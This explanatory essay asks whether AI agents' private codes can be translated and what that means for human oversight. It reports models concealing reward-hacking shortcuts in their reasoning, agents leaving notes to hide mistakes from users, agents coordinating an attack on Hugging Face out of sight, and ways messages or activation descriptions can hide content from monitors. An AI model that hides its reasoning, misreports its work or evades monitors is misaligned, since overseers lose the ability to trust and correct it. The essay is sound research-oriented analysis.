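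Two human languages can have words for different concepts, and some languages reportedly do not distinguish nouns from verbs. Neither difference makes a language alien in Eklund's sense, according to Mahant's (2025) review of Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure*. An English speaker can usually paraphrase the sentences, even if clumsily.

According to Watson's *On the Possibility of Higher Dimensional Languages* (2026), Mahant has also suggested that a language might work more like a map than a sentence. A map of 20 towns shows all 190 distances between pairs at once, and moving one town changes 19 of them. Watson doubts that such a system could be a language. He argues that pictures lack recursion, which lets speakers put one phrase inside another without limit, as in "Anna thinks that Ben knows that Carl lied." He also argues that messages between agents have to be sequential.

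The point about sequence is weak when applied to machines. The numbers in a cache may travel down a cable one after another, but their order of arrival has no meaning, and the receiving model can use thousands of them together. Recursion is a better objection, because a code made of vectors would be as limited as a map unless it could express a thought about another agent's thought.

Even if a map-like code could do this, it might not express anything alien. Mahant reports that Eklund's book treats maps as different in their signs and structure but possibly not in the kind of thing they express. Someone could list all 190 distances in English, though the list would be tedious and much harder to use than the map.

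Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* considers three ways an AI's messages might differ more deeply, all raised earlier by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. The mildest is that the messages might use odd categories, like the one named by the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. People might never get used to such a word, but it describes things the same way "green" does. Machine codes may already have comparably odd categories, as in Bouchacourt and Baroni's picture game.

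A more radical code might have no nouns or predicates, only expressions of logical kinds that human languages lack. No code that machines have developed in experiments so far clearly has this property. Eklund considers it possible because AI systems learn language through general-purpose methods, whereas some linguists think human grammar depends on mental structures specific to language. If they are right, a language that an AI developed for itself might have a different kind of structure from ours. Eklund is cautious about this and accepts that AI systems can learn human languages with their normal structure.

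Messages might also be neither true nor false. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI's output could express constraints on probabilities instead of claims about the world. The averaged embeddings that some models exchange are a bit like this, since a blend with slightly more "yes" than "no" amounts to neither answer. But an English speaker can still express that content by saying that "yes" is slightly more likely.

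A language's appearance can mislead us about how alien its meanings are. Eklund describes a language made only of names, in which "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates and Plato are the same person. The sentence looks alien but means something ordinary. Mahant imagines the reverse case, in which aliens utter English sentences but mean something alien by them. He says we might have to study the speakers' conventions and cognitive capacities, as well as their sentences, to discover this.

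### Do different models form the same concepts?

Researchers can study some of those capacities directly in neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks get larger and learn more tasks, they converge on the same way of representing the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same reality, and a model that learns enough from either will represent that reality.

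Two models' internal numbers are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which things each model treats as similar. Suppose a vision model processes 1,000 photographs and a language model processes their captions. For a photograph of a dog, the researchers find the k photographs that the vision model represents most similarly, where k might be 10. They then find the 10 captions closest to the dog's caption in the language model. If three of the photographs belong with three of those captions, the score for the dog is 3/10. The similarity of the two models is the average over all the items:

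similarity = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 in this example, because any item has about a 1% chance of being among another item's ten neighbours.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. Language models that predicted text better also tended to have representations more like those of vision models. One explanation is that fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one.

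Later studies disagree about how far the convergence goes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming, even between models and human brains, citing the original paper and several studies from 2025. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the view that representations align but finds no good reason for the Platonic part. It argues that models' representations can't converge to reality because reality is not itself a representation.

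Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because they have more layers to compare. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304, so a researcher who reports the best match is more likely to find a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the items so that the two models' representations no longer corresponded, then recalculating the scores.

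*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items showed little tendency to rise with model size, while measures of shared neighbours still rose clearly. Larger models were increasingly alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself might have removed the broader trend, because of how it handles the best match across layers. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the same overall arrangement. Shared neighbours, they point out, are weak evidence that models do, since two models can agree on every item's neighbours and still arrange the items differently overall.

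Shared neighbours might be enough to start translating. If two models both place wolves near dogs and coyotes, a translator can use that to match their representations of wolves, even if the models place wolves at different distances from telephones. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and recommends also looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

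Most of these tests also compare models with each other, and two models could share a concept that no person has. The tests use photographs and text that people produced, which might never reveal concepts a machine formed through a sense that people lack. Huh and colleagues make a similar point about touch, which can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

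Chess provides a stronger test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because a program can become far better than any person without learning from people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its internal numbers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had rejected, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They represented the concept as a list of numbers, v, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

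v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step they compared. Here z is the network's internal state after a move, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The concept is therefore at least as strongly present throughout the line AlphaZero chose. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version that rarely found the right moves, and dropped the 97.6% that couldn't. They also removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns in human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could. This left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

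Four leading grandmasters took part. An earlier version of the paper, Schut and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

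| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else to provoke a pawn move by Black, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones.

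An English speaker can describe every step of that plan, and chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. They were unfamiliar with the combination and with when to look for it. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept in words but say their explanation may not fully capture it. The grandmasters seem to have learned some of it from examples, without having it put into words.

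The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because the first round prompted them to look for stranger moves in general. When the researchers taught concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The results suggest that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts. They don't show what share people can learn, because the researchers had searched only for concepts that a single list of numbers could represent and had removed any that another network couldn't learn.

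### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues note that describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an old one, so a truly new concept may need a new word. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, developed this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in a 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The paper proposes that people and machines build a shared vocabulary, with new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

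The researchers taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. They trained only the numbers that represented each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Both words stood for ideas that people already understand, so the experiment didn't test whether a person can learn a new word for a machine's idea.

A word by itself also doesn't give anyone the concept. Richardson imagines hearing angels say "flurg" and declaring that the English word F will refer to whatever "flurg" refers to. He thinks words like this would let English represent anything an alien language does, though they might not bring direct understanding. He also discusses Eklund's objection that F would not represent the thing in the same way as "flurg" does.

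Examples could convey much of what a translation would miss in concepts like AlphaZero's. Chess players borrowed the German word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would rather not move but has to. A beginner can learn the definition in a minute but may need many games to recognise such positions in time. Players could learn a new word for one of AlphaZero's concepts in the same way, and could then discuss the concept without listing example positions each time. Mahant's objection to coined words doesn't apply here, because we know what kind of thing the concept is, namely a reason to prefer some plans over others.

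### How far translation could go

Someone who knows the code can translate many machine messages in a sentence each. These include GibberLink's tones, and probably much agent shorthand and ordinary words with local meanings.

Other messages need a long explanation, and some also need training. A paragraph could define a category like "grue", but people would make mistakes if they had to use it quickly. Even some of the best chess players in the world seem to need practice with examples to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

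A code could also be too big for anyone to learn, even if every message in it had an English translation. Suppose two machines discuss which of five valves in a factory are open. There are 32 possible combinations. Any claim about the valves allows some combinations and rules out the others, so there are about 4.3 billion possible claims. English can express all of them by combining a few words such as "and", "or" and "not". If the machines had a separate, unrelated word for each claim, a person who learned one word per second would need 136 years to learn them all. Eklund describes an infinite version of such a language, which human minds are too limited to speak.

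A code could be just as hard to follow if it kept changing. A University of Oxford researcher has formalised systems in which messages change the rules for interpreting later messages. A person who joined such a conversation after 10,000 messages might have to work through all of them to understand the next one.

Richardson would not call a language alien just because its sentences were too long for us, if we understood its basic types of expression. That seems right as a point about meaning, but a reader who runs out of memory or time still can't follow the message.

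None of the philosophical arguments rules out a radically untranslatable code, and none of the experiments so far has found one. Strong evidence would be hard to get, because even if researchers had complete access to two machines and still couldn't work out what their messages meant after years of study, the code might just be very large. For machines that learn from human text and work on human tasks, the size and speed of a code seem much more likely to keep people from understanding it than alien concepts do.

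## How can people find out what a machine code says?

Even if people could translate most machine codes in principle, they would still have to work out how. The difficulty depends largely on what information and access they have. An eavesdropper may have only recorded messages. A company that runs the agents can also look up their inputs, send the agents its own messages and inspect the numbers inside them.

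### Translating from messages alone

Unsupervised machine translation translates between languages without any pairs of matching sentences. It relies on words with similar meanings appearing near similar words. In English descriptions of photographs, "giraffe" often appears near "tree" and seldom near "surfboard". A symbol in an unknown code that has the same pattern of neighbours may well mean "giraffe".

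In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate codes that neural networks had invented. One network, the sender, described a photograph using six symbols from a set of 64, and another, the receiver, had to find it among ten. The researchers took a language model already trained on English and trained it further on the recorded messages, so that it represented both languages in one internal space. They then trained it to repair damaged sentences, and to translate messages into English and back without losing the original.

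Levy and colleagues compared the translations with captions people had written for the same photographs. On a common measure of shared words and phrases, which runs from 0 to 100, the translations averaged between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the game. These scores are very low, but messages from untrained agents scored only 0.07, and the same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, for which it had fewer examples. They also used a neural network to rate how well each translation fitted its photograph. The best set of translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for random messages.

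The translations often named the main object but missed finer details, and they sometimes added things that were not in the photograph. One ended with "and a mouse" when there was no mouse. Levy and colleagues suspect that the translator had learned to write captions of a typical length and added words to reach it.

This decoder also had more help than a real eavesdropper might have. The researchers knew that the messages described photographs, and they had a large collection of English captions of similar photographs. Someone who didn't know what two machines were discussing wouldn't know which English texts to compare with the messages. Each training run produced its own code, so a translator for one pair of agents would be of little use for another.

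### Matching symbols to scenes

A record of what the sender saw makes the job much easier. Suppose one warehouse robot tells another which parcel to fetch. Parcels are red or blue, and each is a box or a tube. The decoder has 20 two-symbol messages and knows which parcel each one was about. The table shows how often each symbol occurred with each feature:

| Symbol | Red | Blue | Tube | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
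| 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Symbol 4 occurs with red parcels every time, but it also occurs with tubes eight times out of ten, because most of the red parcels happened to be tubes. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, rank such matches by mutual information, which is how many bits the symbol gives about the feature:

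I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here x is whether the message contains the symbol, y is whether the parcel has the feature, and the sum covers all four combinations. Symbol 4 and red are both present in half the messages and both absent in the rest, so I is 1 bit. Symbol 4 and tubes are both present in eight messages and both absent in eight, but only one is present in the other four, so I is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits.

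Boldt and Mortensen's program adds the strongest match to its dictionary, deletes that match from the record and counts again. Once it has deleted "4 means red", no 4s are left, so the eight times 4 coincided with tubes can't produce a second, false entry. The program also handles sequences of symbols. In a code that neural networks invented to describe coloured shapes, it found that 32 meant "circle", 7 7 meant "not blue" and 6 12 6 12 meant "green or yellow".

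Boldt and Mortensen tested the program on artificial languages whose dictionaries they knew, because an invented code has no dictionary to check the results against. The program beat older methods by a wide margin, and most of its mistakes were only one symbol or feature too many or too few. It did worst when the record was short, when the sequences for different meanings overlapped, and when one form expressed several meanings at once.

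Someone also has to decide which features to record. If the robots' symbols referred to weight but the record listed only colour and shape, the program might find false matches. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents would cause the same problem, because they used symbols to compare two pictures instead of to name objects.

The list of features can include relationships between things. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) gave a sender five neighbouring numbers from a longer sequence, with one of the five hidden. The receiver was given the whole sequence and had to pick out the hidden number. Since the sender wasn't given that number, it had to describe its position, for example as just to the right of 3. The researchers counted how often each part of a message occurred with each number and position. Some messages combined a number with a direction, while others couldn't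 be divided into parts and meant something like "second in the sequence".

### Matching beliefs

Counting works best when signals recur, but a message made of vectors may never recur exactly. The sender may also be describing a situation that people would describe differently. *Translating Neuralese* therefore treats a message and an English sentence as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

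One of its test cases is a game in which two cars have to cross a junction without seeing each other. Suppose a message from one car means, to a listener that knows the code, a 90% chance that the sender is north of the junction and a 10% chance that it is south. The sentence "I'm at the top" might give an English speaker chances of 80% and 20%, and "wait" might give 50% and 50%. The method measures the mismatch as

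mismatch = Σ p(situation | message) ln [p(situation | message) / p(situation | sentence)]

and averages it over the contexts in which the message is likely to occur. "I'm at the top" has a mismatch of 0.04 and "wait" has one of 0.37, so the method chooses "I'm at the top".

A translator could instead choose whichever sentence makes the listener act correctly, but that can spread false beliefs. In another example, the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the speaker's shape. The speaker has a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides, or a large shape with few sides. The listener's language has only the words "many" and "few". If the speaker has the hexagon, "many" is true but also fits the small shape, so the translator would have to say "few", which is false, to get the listener to pull the right lever.

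Choosing translations by matching beliefs usually leads to sensible actions too. In a simplified game with one message, a rational listener and rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with an average mismatch of D lowers the reward by at most √(2D). A mismatch of 0.02 would therefore lower it by at most 0.2.

The method needs access to the agents, or at least a model of when they send each message, as well as records of people playing the same game in English. It worked well when the players had to identify colours or birds. In the driving game, a simulated human listener that read the translations correctly guessed which of two situations the sender was in only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agents using their own code were right 85% of the time, and people using English 77%. The translator could choose only from phrases used in about 400 human games, and it would have no phrases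 at all for a task that only machines do.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

Someone with access to a model's internals can use another language model to describe its hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take hidden states and a question in English as input and answer the question. In about a million training examples, the models had to use the hidden states alone to answer questions about a text or predict nearby words.

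They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool for inspecting a model's internals. For models that followed hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that needed no access to the internals beat the oracle.

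An oracle often guesses wrong, and it doesn't express uncertainty because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train it to. Its answers can also be too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety questions in which about half the answers were too vague. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts when researchers trained them further on the secret-keeping models.

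A question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that asks no questions. One model describes a hidden state in a few short paragraphs, and a second model tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

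The team used these descriptions to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, as though it had classified the user as a Russian speaker. That led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found questions translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

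A description tool normally works for one model, but Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that it can also work on lightly retrained versions of that model. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of a version with a secret word, then translated the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that ordinary descriptions of such models' hidden states named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The secret word wasn't in the text the models were reading, so these results answer the common objection that the tools merely reproduce that text.

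Researchers built both kinds of tool to study the internal processing of a single model. Decoding latent messages between agents is a natural next use, but many of these messages are KV caches, and a tool trained on hidden states would have to be retrained to decode them.

### Testing a translation

Suppose a decoder decides that "@D8fB", from the sick alien experiment, means "give the second treatment slowly". The decoder can test this translation by predicting what the other agent will do when it receives the code, then checking. It can also send the English sentence in place of the code and see whether the agent does the same thing. Or it can change one character, predict how the instruction will change, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. These tests would rule out many wrong translations, although, as Quine would point out, rival translations could still pass.

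Lipinski and colleagues tested their dictionary by using it to write messages to the receiver, which picked the right number over 78% of the time. With the original sender, it had done so over 90% of the time. Levy and colleagues suggest a similar test for their method, in which the receiver would get a message that had been translated into English and back.

Success at a task is a weak test of a translation if the task is easy. In the driving game, two agents using their own code succeeded in 71% of games. The success rate was 67% when the researchers translated a person's messages for an agent, and still 64% when they chose the translations at random. The cars could evidently cross the junction most of the time without understanding each other.

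People can learn more by changing one part of a message and seeing what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse about a carrot that ended in "grab it". The description of the model's hidden state at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning a rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states and added the difference between them to the model's own state. About half the time, the model then used a different rhyme, most often "mouse" or "house".

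That edit might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". In another test, the user asked for an odd number but the instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word names a number, so the description seems to have included something the model was using to choose.

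### Why a fluent translation can be false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four description tools that Anthropic released for openly available models. A separate language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. But the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

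In one example, a text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A tool that Lek and colleagues either trained themselves or took from the release correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but replaced the name with "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented ones. Some claims that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model's thinking, since a model may plan a rhyme that isn't in the text, but invented names are harder to defend this way.

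The training allows this because it rewards only the reconstruction, so a false description is good enough if the second model can work back from it to the right hidden state. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a deliberate attempt to produce such descriptions. Training normally begins with plausible summaries written by Claude, but the experimenters asked Claude for false ones. Of the resulting tool's claims, 99.3% were implausible, yet its reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation, almost as much as the 70% for a tool trained normally.

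This may be partly because the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps the reconstruction a lot. The false claims might also follow a pattern. If the first model always describes cookery texts as being about shipbuilding, the second can learn that "shipbuilding" means cookery. The description would then be another code that looked like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. But that test would miss this kind of code, because a model that could process both languages would still treat the French word for "shipbuilding" as meaning cookery.

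The experiment used a small model, and larger ones do better. About 64% of the claims that Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 made about general themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby positions, and confirming anything important by another method.

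### When the message carries more than its meaning

A translation can also be correct and still miss how a message affects the machine that receives it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy began to favour owls too, although it had never seen the instruction.

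The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training could make only a very restricted kind of change. Feng and colleagues think the restriction favours simple changes, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than learning many small facts about numbers.

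Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student had to start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weaker effects when the starting weights differed. They compared each student with control students that had trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

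Translating one of these lists as "some more numbers" would be correct, because the preference shows up only as a slight bias in which numbers the teacher chose. Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with random ones that kept only how often each number occurred. These still had 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. A careful analyst could therefore sometimes notice that the numbers were unusual, but nothing in them would point to owls. The signal can also be concentrated in a few places. In the number lists that *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) analysed, five tokens per list accounted for about 67% of the measured difference between a model with a preference for owls and a neutral one.

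The student models changed because they trained on thousands of lists. An agent that only reads a message doesn't normally change its weights, so this result doesn't show that agents can pass each other hidden information in conversation. But developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and people can't find out how that text will change a model just by reading it.

A better check is to train one copy of the receiving model on the messages and another on similar messages from an unbiased sender, then compare the two. Direct questions can miss a difference between them. Feng and colleagues found that many student models, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the name of the model itself. The same students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story.

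## What would oversight need if people could not read the messages?

People who run AI agents often have to decide quickly whether to let them continue, and at present they can base that decision partly on what the agents write. If the agents used a code of their own, decoding it would take time, and a fluent translation might still be false.

### What readable messages give an overseer

Suppose one agent manages a town's batteries, another manages its car chargers, and they agree by message when each will use power. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven electricity grid could cause a widespread blackout. The town would therefore want a human operator to oversee these agents.

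An operator who can read the messages may get an early warning. If the battery agent writes that it will report a failed safety test as passed, the operator can step in before anyone relies on the result. According to Scribner, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some AI models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users. Such instructions would be much harder to find in a hidden state.

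People can also use messages to find out why a system made a decision. If the chargers all switch off at six o'clock, the operator can look for the message that led to it instead of guessing the reason from the demand figures.

After a blackout, investigators would use the same messages as evidence. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face on a message board that nobody had approved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. If they had worked eight-hour days and done nothing but read, they would have had, between them, about seven seconds for each of the agents' 70,000 messages and files. Even when messages are in plain English, investigators of a large incident need software to help them decide what to read.

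Readable messages are also useful as a warning only if somebody notices them in time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

Finally, a person can take an agent's place. If the charger agent fails, the operator can read its last few messages and reply to the battery agent in English. If the agents used their own code instead, this would be the most demanding use, because the operator would have to read and write the code quickly, while investigators can wait weeks for a decoder.

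The three kinds of distance from human language therefore affect these uses differently:

| Distance from human language | Early warning | Explanation | Evidence | Taking an agent's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In form, such as English sent as tones | Works with a live decoder | Works with a decoder | Works with a decoder | Works if the decoder can also encode replies |
| In structure, such as vectors or dense shorthand | Mostly lost without a fast translator | Slow | Possible if investigators can decode the record later | Lost for most people |
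| In meaning, such as familiar words with local meanings | Unreliable, because a worrying message can look harmless | Misleading without definitions | Needs a record of actions too | Risky, because the person may misuse a word |

Distance in meaning may be the most dangerous of the three for an overseer, even when it is small. An overseer who sees a stream of numbers knows that they don't understand it, but may read "choose the red one" without realising that "red" has become a nickname. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) quotes Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, the company behind the simulated towns, as saying that observability is not the same as understandability. Emergence had complete transcripts of its agents' conversations, but much of the text was impenetrable on a first reading.

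### Readable messages can still mislead

An agent can write a clear sentence that is false or that leaves out the part that matters. Training can make this more likely without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes finding this effect in an existing training run.

The run involved reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. A model might make a faulty program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Google penalized such shortcuts to discourage them, but the penalty accidentally depended on the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

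*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, it took 126 in a similar batch at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half.

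In a comparable run, Google removed the written reasoning from view, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer shortcuts, though both runs were small and neither was part of a released Google model. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading, but an overseer had less reason to be reassured when it mentioned nothing wrong.

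The experiment involved one model's reasoning, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with messages between agents, for example by penalising agents whenever they wrote to each other about breaking a rule. The agents might stop breaking the rule, or they might only stop writing about it. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a transcript that looks harmless is weak evidence that they are behaving well.

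Some models are also better than others at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew it when the model was released because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet. Overseers should find out how much control a model has before they trust its reasoning, although having this control doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

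What models write still deserves some weight, though. FirstPrinciples, a science website, notes that large models seem to use natural language as working memory for complex tasks. A model that has to write down a plan in order to carry it out can't easily omit it. Similarly, the battery agent has to tell the charger agent enough for it to act. Text that the agents need for their work is therefore better evidence than an explanation they write for a person afterwards, because a wrong explanation wouldn't affect the work.

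### Should developers have to keep AI readable?

The best-known argument for protecting readable reasoning comes from a July 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Tech.co's *Big Tech Researchers Issue Strict Warning About How AI Thinks* quotes their view that AI systems that think in human language offer "a unique opportunity for AI safety", because people can check the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that future systems might not reason this way unless developers worked to preserve it. They accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and recommended combining it with other safety methods.

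Microsoft wants a firmer rule. In November 2025, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Semafor that people must be able to control AI models in language they understand (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). The company's draft code of conduct followed in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Scribner reports that it prohibits Microsoft's models from using neuralese, either to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes the draft's reason: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

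Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental penalty as an example of why. This practice helps keep the text honest, while Microsoft's rule helps ensure that there is text to read. A company could follow Google's practice with a model that reasoned entirely in vectors, since there would be no text to penalise. Under Microsoft's rule, a model that had to write English might still learn to write misleading English.

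Official guidance has begun to cover communication between agents in general terms. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, comes with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Its ten principles include auditability, legibility, human oversight and stability in systems with many agents. The English requirement in Ecma's Natural Language Interaction Protocol is more specific, but it doesn't rule out private formats.

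A rule against neuralese would have to define it carefully. All language models compute in vectors, and engineers routinely save and reuse KV caches, so a rule against moving vectors or caches between machines would ban a lot of ordinary engineering. A better test might be whether the cache came entirely from text that people can read. If an agent passes on the cache it calculated from a 20-page contract, an overseer can read the contract, but if the agent has also added 40 steps of latent reasoning, the overseer has no text for those steps.

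If the rule also covered text such as "@D8fB", it would be much harder to write, because it would have to define unreadable text. Pharmacists can read doctors' abbreviations but most patients cannot, so the rule would have to specify who must be able to understand a message, and perhaps how long they may take.

One objection to such rules is that they waste time and money. Scribner reports that in the LatentMAS study, agents communicating without words used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens than agents using text. That would be a substantial saving for a company running millions of agents. But later tests found that wordless messages often gave no gain in accuracy, so on current evidence a rule requiring text would make agents slower and more expensive, though not less capable.

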